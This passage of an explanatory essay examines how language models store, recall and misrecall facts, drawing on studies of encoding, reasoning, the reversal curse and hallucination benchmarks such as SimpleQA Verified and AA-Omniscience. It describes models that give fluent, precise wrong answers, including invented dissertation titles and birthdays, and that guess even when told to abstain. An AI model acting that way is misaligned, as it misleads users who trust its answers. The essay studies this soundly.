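The writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known description of this kind of memory in his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which compares the chatbot to a compressed photograph. The JPEG format is lossy, meaning it shrinks files by discarding detail that it can't restore. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps much of the information on the web, but that someone looking for an exact sequence will only ever get an approximation.

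He is right on the main point, because a model thousands of times smaller than its training text has to lose most of it. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) also argue that language models are best understood as lossy compression, in which training keeps only the information that helps with prediction. They report that pretrained models come close to a theoretical limit on the efficiency of this compression.

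Chiang also explains the errors well by comparing them to those of Xerox photocopiers whose compression software sometimes changed the figures in a document. The altered numbers were "readable but incorrect", so nobody could see that anything was wrong. A language model similarly fills a gap with a number of the right form, and often roughly the right size, in a fluent sentence. The plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment shows how this happens, since a model learns what dates look like long before it learns which person each one belongs to.

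But a language model loses detail much less evenly than a JPEG does. JPEG software applies the same rules across the whole image, whereas what a language model keeps depends on how often, and in how many ways, people have repeated something. Chiang's claim that exact sequences can't be found is wrong for heavily repeated text, as the nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter* shows. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) refines the comparison by pointing out that some parts of the picture are much less blurred than others, and that passages a model has memorised exactly lose nothing.

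The comparison with compression also doesn't account for facts that a model has stored but can't use. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model had memorised nearly every word of the biographies, but it still failed nine questions out of ten. Storing the text more accurately wouldn't have helped. The model needed to have read the same facts in other words and in another order.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the Computational Complexity blog, compares a language model to frozen orange juice concentrate rather than a blurry JPEG. It treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and the model adds fresh randomness when it writes. The comparison describes sampling well and explains why a model can produce an endless supply of new sentences, which a JPEG can't.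 It also suggests why details go missing. The 7 in "37 per cent" is close to random for a program that predicts text, because almost nothing else in the language depends on it, so the model may well add a different digit when it writes the sentence again.

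## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Allen-Zhu and Li used a small model and invented text, so their experiment doesn't show how often commercial models fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten tasks about each to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall.

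### One fact, ten tasks

One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The model has to:

- continue the opening of the article, which breaks off at "along with bassist"
- read the same opening and answer a question about the bassist's name
- answer two direct questions about the bassist's name without seeing the article, one worded like the article and one more conversational
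- answer two reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band
- answer multiple-choice versions of the four direct and reverse questions

The model passes a task if it gets most of its eight attempts right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two tasks that include the article's opening. It counts as known only if the model passes all four open questions asked without the article.

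A model might complete the article with Paterson's name and answer both direct questions correctly, but usually answer "Deacon Blue" to the reverse questions. The fact is then encoded but not known. Calderon and colleagues repeat the questions with reasoning switched on, so that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. If it now passes all four, they class the fact as recalled with reasoning, and if not, as a recall failure. If the model fails both article tasks, they record an encoding failure, unless reasoning still leads it to the answer. They always leave reasoning off in the article tasks, because a model might otherwise work out the name instead of remembering it.

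### How much the strongest models store and recall

The table gives percentages of the facts for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 31.6 |
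| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost seven in eight of the facts that it could not recall even with reasoning. In Google's open-weight Gemma models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter version, while the share stored but not recallable rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

Some of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task or question would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know 66 per cent. This example exaggerates the effect, because real results for the same fact are not independent. GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions, which ask in the same direction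 as the source text, for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only about 65 per cent. Someone who asks only direct questions would therefore see recall fail for about 17 per cent of encoded facts, about half the 35 per cent that the headline figures suggest.

A model can also be marked correct on some numerical facts without having the exact figure. If the reference answer is 120k, the grading instructions count 115k and 124k as correct and 113k as wrong, while "around 100k" is neither and is left out of the score. Calderon and colleagues approved "approximately 160 million" as an answer for iPhone sales of 159.2 million.

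### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from little-read articles are much harder to recall than to store. Among the fifth of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent and, without reasoning, could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts. Among the fifth from the least viewed pages, it encoded 94.5 per cent and could recall only 63.3 per cent of those. Small models had much larger gaps in encoding, so obscurity seems to limit what a small model stores and what a large model can retrieve.

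Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. For the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed 74 per cent of the reverse questions, about nine points fewer than the direct ones. Researchers call this the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. This is consistent with the results from the invented biographies, where the model tied each fact to the text before it.

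In the multiple-choice versions, however, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the answer themselves. The test is too weak to show this, because the options include the band's name. A model that can recall Paterson from Love and Money, but not the reverse, can check each option in that direction and pick the one that fits. It can also rule out the option Friends Again, because the question already mentions that band.

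### The same thing under another name

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between formal and conversational wordings of the same questions and found no significant difference in any of them. But both versions keep the same names, and names matter a great deal.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name used for the person or thing in each question, so the correct answer stayed the same. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which, for example, send a reader who types "NYT" to *The New York Times*. Their test set, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names, and they ran it on 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and several open-weight ones.

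The open model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changing the name can also help. The model gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered soccer when the question used the name Pepillo II. The title of a Wikipedia article therefore isn't always the best cue for recalling a fact.

In a pilot test with 14,489 pairs of names, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7 per cent of pairs. This understates the problem, because pairs it got wrong under both names count as consistent. When it was right under the article's title, it was wrong under the other name about 40 per cent of the time. When it was wrong under the title, it was right under the other name about 8 per cent of the time.

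All 13 models changed some of their answers when the name in a question was written differently or replaced with another name for the same thing. Differences in accents, capitals and punctuation did little harm, misspellings did somewhat more, and aliases and abbreviations did the most. Initials such as NYT were among the hardest. Accuracy rose both with how often the training text used the name in the question and with how often it mentioned the person under any name. This suggests that models partly connect the different names for one thing rather than learning separate facts about each.

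Not all of these failures are what Calderon and colleagues call lost keys, facts that a model has stored but cannot recall. A model that never learned that Jack Back is David Guetta is missing a fact, though not the one the question asks for. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Not knowing that the names refer to the same thing could therefore explain many of this model's changed answers.

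### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning helps most with facts that a model has encoded. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. The Gemma models had no special training in thinking step by step. Telling them to do so made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less consistently right.

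Reasoning can help a model recall facts even when they need no deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for this by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with other text. One is that the model does more computation with every token it writes. The researchers filled the space with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on a set of hard factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on an easier set. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the amount of computation matters. More filler eventually made the answers worse.

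Extra text before the answer can correct a near miss. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its normal reasoning, which contained no useful facts, and after the long filler, but not after the short one.

Reasoning also helps recall because related facts act as cues. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had listed, with the answer removed, and it named Birendra again. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of recalled facts helped more than filler.

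Because the model supplies its own cues, a false one can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the reasoning with a search tool. On the hard questions, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, which explains part of these gaps, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

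*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, four reasoning models did not recall facts as well as they could, and that explicitly telling them to think step by step could improve their recall. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their access to stored facts. But when asked for a statistic, a model may reason its way to an estimate instead of recalling the figure, as Claude did when it worked out a growth rate for the end of 1945.

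### Right answers without a stored fact

A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name.

Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, that earlier researchers had used to study where models store facts. Of these, 510 probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. The two groups may overlap. The team also invented people, whom no model could have read about, and for each of three models collected more than 8,000 prompts about them that the model still answered consistently.

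Shortcuts and recall also look different inside the models. The researchers disrupted a model's processing of the subject's name, then restored one part at a time to see which brought back the answer. For facts the model had probably memorised, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name helped most. That pattern did not appear for shortcuts or guesses. The sorting into recall, shortcuts and guesses is approximate, because the researchers' filters miss some shortcuts and they used Wikipedia page views to estimate what a model had memorised.

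The same doubt applies to Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, because the article's opening can reveal the answer. One worked example in their marking instructions says that Nova Scotia, although almost surrounded by water, has a climate closer to "continental", which a reader could nearly guess from the word "although". The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the context, and few people could guess a bassist's name, but their estimate of the share of facts encoded may still be slightly too high.

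Guessing is a bigger problem with statistics. If a model can tell from similar countries that a rate lies between 30 and 40 per cent, and answers need only be correct to the nearest whole number, a random guess within that range is right about one time in ten. Claude Opus 5 may therefore have estimated some of the African statistics it got right, rather than recalled them.

### Are the African statistics missing or out of reach?

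Afolabi and colleagues describe the statistical record on African countries as "almost entirely absent" from the model they tested. They cite Calderon and colleagues' distinction between encoding failures and recall failures, but their results can't separate the two because they never showed a model the text around a figure and let it continue.

Both studies could still be right, because they chose very different facts. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles because models were likely to have stored them. Even a little-read article describes its subject in prose, and other websites copy it, whereas many survey figures appear in only one table.

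The selection of facts from Wikipedia probably also excluded many statistics, because each fact needed a reverse question with only one correct answer. An area of 3,995 square kilometres can identify a district of Punjab, but several places may share a vaccination rate of 37 per cent. Checks on the reverse questions removed 31.5 per cent of the facts at one stage and 13.1 per cent of the rest later. The high encoding rates are therefore weak evidence of how well models store figures from statistical tables, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold outside Wikipedia.

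Some evidence suggests that models hold more statistical information than they give in their answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a probe to predict figures such as county unemployment and company assets from the activations of open-weight models. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' written answers, and it needed only a few dozen known figures for training. But the same method can fill in missing data, so it may be estimating figures from what a model has learned about similar places and companies rather than retrieving stored ones. Qian and colleagues' result is closer to a failure to recall a stored figure, since GPT-5 often picked the exact economic value after first choosing the option to say it did not know.

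Applying the encoding test to the African figures would help settle the question. Researchers could cut off sentences and table rows from the 2024 Nigerian survey report just before each figure and ask a model to continue. The model might be able to estimate a missing figure from others in the table, so researchers would also need a comparison, such as a similar survey published after the model's training ended. With an open-weight model, they could check whether it gives the true figure a higher probability than nearby false ones.

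If a model completed the Nigerian figures much more accurately than the newer ones but still failed the plain questions, the Nigerian figures would be encoded, and reasoning or better cues might help the model recall them. If it did no better on the Nigerian figures, they would probably be missing, though not certainly, because Orhan's models could recognise sentences that they could not recite.

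## Short-answer tests and why models guess

A model that lacks a figure, or can't retrieve it, could answer "I don't know", but many models give a precise wrong answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

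They also asked three chatbots about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). GPT-4o recalled the gist fairly well, naming the right university and the year 2002, but it made up the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The DeepSeek chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2007.

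Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining causes the errors and that later training doesn't remove them because of the way developers test models.

### Judging statements and producing them

Their argument begins with an easier task than answering a question, which is judging whether a given statement is true. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random false ones. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. The main result links the two tasks:

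error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training text. Intuitively, a model that writes only true statements must be ruling out false ones, so a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will write some false ones.

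Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. It misjudges every true statement and no false ones, which is an error rate of 50 per cent. V is 1, E is 364, and δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The formula gives

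error rate when answering ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7 per cent

which matches what we would expect from a model that picks dates at random, since it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because people who write about someone's birthday nearly always give the date. Its δ would be close to 1, so the formula would set no minimum error rate. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability up or down would reduce the training penalty. In effect, the model learns to give a date, as people who know it do.

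### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the training text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20 per cent of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will be about people whose birthday is not in the text, and a calibrated model can only guess at the answers.

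The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, adds corrections for chance:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that are one-offs and N is the number of statements. Suppose that there are 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them one-offs, and that the model is perfectly calibrated:

- minimum error rate: 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 ≈ 18 per cent
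- error rate that a good method can achieve: 0.20 − 0.20/365 + 13/10,000 ≈ 20 per cent

With one million statements, the chance correction alone is about 12 percentage points and the minimum falls to 8 per cent, so the theorem is informative only for large collections.

The theorem uses one-off facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, and it holds even for a model that remembers every one-off perfectly. Real models don't remember them all. In the experiments with invented biographies, models usually needed many exposures to a fact before they could recall it. Actual error rates before any further training should therefore be well above the theorem's minimum.

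The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from any pattern. A statistic is only partly arbitrary, because a model can often estimate its rough size. If the argument carries over to statistics, it applies to the digits the model can't estimate.

### How far the argument reaches

*Innovation* (2026) objects that the theorem builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is whatever the source of the training text can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a sentence absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that all the training text is valid. A false statement then can't have come from the training text, so the minimum applies under either definition. Real training text contains errors, but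 Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate.

The argument also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem shows only that a calibrated model must make errors, and the chatbots people use are often no longer calibrated. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Since developers can train a chatbot to abstain, pretraining can't be the only reason chatbots guess.

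Another limitation, which matters more for statistics, is that the theorem counts all wrong answers equally. If the true figure is 37 per cent, an answer of 34 per cent is as wrong as one of 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result is about exact recall and doesn't predict how far off the guesses will be.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student gets a higher expected score by guessing, and so does a model. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined use this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may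 score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They argue that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't outweigh the rest. Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers in the main tests and to state the deduction in the question. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, then

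expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. So if k = t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Random birthday | 40% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
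| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −5.00 | −1.00 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold because no single rule for when to answer works well under every hidden penalty for wrong answers. A model that abstains unless it is 90 per cent sure does badly on a test with a threshold of 50 per cent, and vice versa. If the question states the threshold, one model can do well on all these tests.

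This part of the paper argues from incentives and includes no experiment in which a change of marking made a model guess less. Such incentives probably matter, but they clearly don't force developers to build models that guess. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that, on a test of 1,000 short factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Anthropic and Google compete on the same leaderboards, so much of the difference must come from their own choices in training.

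### SimpleQA and its margins for numbers

The questions Epoch AI uses are derived from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains that older question sets had become too easy. OpenAI chose hard questions for SimpleQA, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 per cent. Each question has a single short answer, which makes marking simple.

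Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that SimpleQA was less varied than it looked. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of its answers were dates. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, corrected wrong answers, balanced the subjects and kept 1,000 questions. By Epoch AI's count, 22 per cent of the answers in the new set are dates, 20 per cent are people, 19 per cent are numbers and 15 per cent are places.

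They also changed the marking of numbers. The original instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. The new version allows a margin that depends on the size and kind of the number:

| Kind of number | Margin | Share of numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
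| Above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |

The remaining 8 per cent were identifiers or faulty values, to which a margin doesn't apply. There were 8,282 UN Volunteers serving in 2019, and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct. A model that answered 8,333 failed under the old rule but now passes. For large numbers, the rule comes close to accepting gist recall. The correct answer to a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, but 2.2 million would pass.

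The change gives a rough idea of how many errors are near misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 1,073 questions that remained at that stage rose from 56.5 to 58.4 per cent, a gain of about 20 questions. About 200 of the questions had numerical answers, so the gain would equal about one in ten of those. Some of the rise could be chance variation between runs.

Haas and colleagues balanced the answer types partly so that a weakness with dates, for example, wouldn't distort the total. But their results table combines all the types, so it doesn't show whether models recall names better than dates or numbers. The tests on African countries and American counties are better evidence on that question.

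The table shows results for five of the 13 models they tested in 2025, with no search or other tools.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 35.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% |

When they answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 56 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4 54 per cent. Opus 4 answered only about a third of the questions, so it gave far fewer right answers than Gemini and also far fewer wrong ones, about 16 per 100 questions compared with Gemini's 44.

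The main score for SimpleQA, called F1, combines the first two columns as a harmonic mean. It simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (N + c + w)

where c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. Answering one more question adds 1 to the bottom line whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the top line only if it is right. A guess therefore raises the score whenever the model's confidence is more than half its current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 55.6 per cent, that means any guess with a better than 28 per cent chance of being right. F1 discourages wild guesses, but it still pays a model to give answers that are probably wrong.

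Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has tried to eliminate abstention from the test by adding an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models. Across the models it retested, the average share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. The new scores better measure how much a model can recall, but they don't measure how often it would guess without encouragement. The change also shows how easily a prompt can turn abstentions into guesses.

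### What a hallucination rate counts

Published hallucination rates can differ widely for the same set of answers because they divide by different totals. Suppose that out of N questions a model gets c right, w wrong and h partly right, and declines d. Then:

- accuracy = c / N
- wrong answers per question = w / N
- wrong answers per answer given = w / (c + w), leaving out partly right answers
- hallucination rate, as the testing company Artificial Analysis defines it = w / (w + h + d)
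- net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

The company's rate leaves correct answers out of the total. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so the rate alone doesn't show how often the model fails.

Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, take a test of 100 questions. Alder gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. Birch gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines 40.

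| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers per question | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong answers per answer given | 16% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 75% | 33% |
| Net score | 65 | 20 |

Alder is twice as accurate as Birch and gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is more than double Birch's. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the third row, which gives the chance that an answer the model offers is wrong. The fourth row is useful for other purposes, such as choosing a model that should pass a question to a search tool when it doesn't know the answer.

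### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test for which Artificial Analysis defined this rate. The test has 6,000 questions, generated by software from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models answer from memory, with instructions to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. A wrong answer loses one point, so by the formula above, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure.

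A second model marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The marking instructions treat 24.8 as correct, 28.0 as wrong, and 25 as partly correct. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a partly correct one scores zero. This favors gist recall more than a plain right-or-wrong test does. A model that remembers only "about 25" can give that answer and score zero, while a precise guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right would lose 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9).

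When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent each, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 per cent right, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent.

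Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 reached 57 per cent accuracy and a net score of 20. It later reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra, led with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy and launched a version with 3,000 questions, on which most models scored lower. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67.

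The table shows wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from these published figures. All are approximate because of rounding, and the last row is for the harder version.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
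| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was higher, as with Alder and Birch. About 13 per cent of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were wrong. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it abstained, even though its instructions were to abstain unless confident.

Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4 per cent each, so each gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so Argon's accuracy is at most about 66 per cent. Argon therefore fails to give a full answer to at least a third of these questions but is rarely wrong, while Fable 5.2 answers about nine in ten and gets about one in eight of those answers wrong. Which model is better depends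 on whether the user can check the answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines nearly everything, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent.

Anthropic reports a similar trade-off between two versions of one model. On factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so only about half of its additional answers must have been right. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1 per cent right and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It got the other 27 per cent wrong, which is nearly a third of the questions it answered. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41 per cent right.

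Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10 per cent of the company's main index of model ability, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5 per cent. A wrong guess can therefore lower a model's overall ranking.

But using the hallucination rate means that a model can learn more, make no additional mistakes, and still score lower on the index. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the nine questions in 100 that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 per cent, adding 0.10 points to the index. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57 to 60 per cent, subtracting 0.14 points. Using wrong answers per question instead of the hallucination rate would avoid this.

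### The same questions with search

Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as search score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model working from memory scores 55 per cent. This is the clearest measure of how much search can help, but the questions suit search unusually well. Each original question had at least two web pages supporting its answer, supplied by different people, so a search engine has a good chance of finding one. Haas and colleagues also removed questions whose sources conflicted. Search helped far less with the statistics for American counties.

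Jackson and colleagues argue that a model also needs some knowledge to search efficiently, because it must first understand the context and acronyms in a question. Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### What the questions leave out

The questions in these tests are generally much harder than the ones people usually ask. Haas and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly, and Jackson and colleagues checked that their questions were difficult by testing them on models from many companies. A model that gets 55 per cent of such questions right will do much better on everyday ones. Filtering may also put particular companies' models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each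 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, perhaps because the filter kept questions that GPT-4o or an earlier Claude model got wrong.

In other ways the questions are easier than real ones. Google's FACTS Parametric test starts from questions that interest many users, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) says that Wikipedia must support every answer, so that models have probably seen the answer in training. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because their sources were on sites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. A figure printed only in a national survey report is less likely to pass either filter, and the tests on African countries suggest that models do worst on such figures.

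AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when unsure and Epoch AI tells them to guess, while most people who look something up ordinarily give neither instruction. Results on short questions may also be a poor guide to long answers. The SimpleQA paper leaves open whether a model that does well on single facts makes fewer errors in a long reply containing dozens of facts.

The best scores on AA-Omniscience don't seem to come from models having seen the questions before. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the net scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on average. On another test, SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions in training.

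For someone checking a source, the biggest gap in AA-Omniscience comes from a rule meant to make the test fairer. Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of a subject rather than of a particular document, so their software rewrites or removes questions that depend on a particular document. For example, it deleted a question about when the documentation for the programming language Python 3.13 was last modified. Law is the main exception, because legal questions often have to refer to particular provisions. The rule removes the kind of question a user asks when they want the percentage in the housing charity's report or the exact words of a sentence in it.

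## Invented quotations and references in published work

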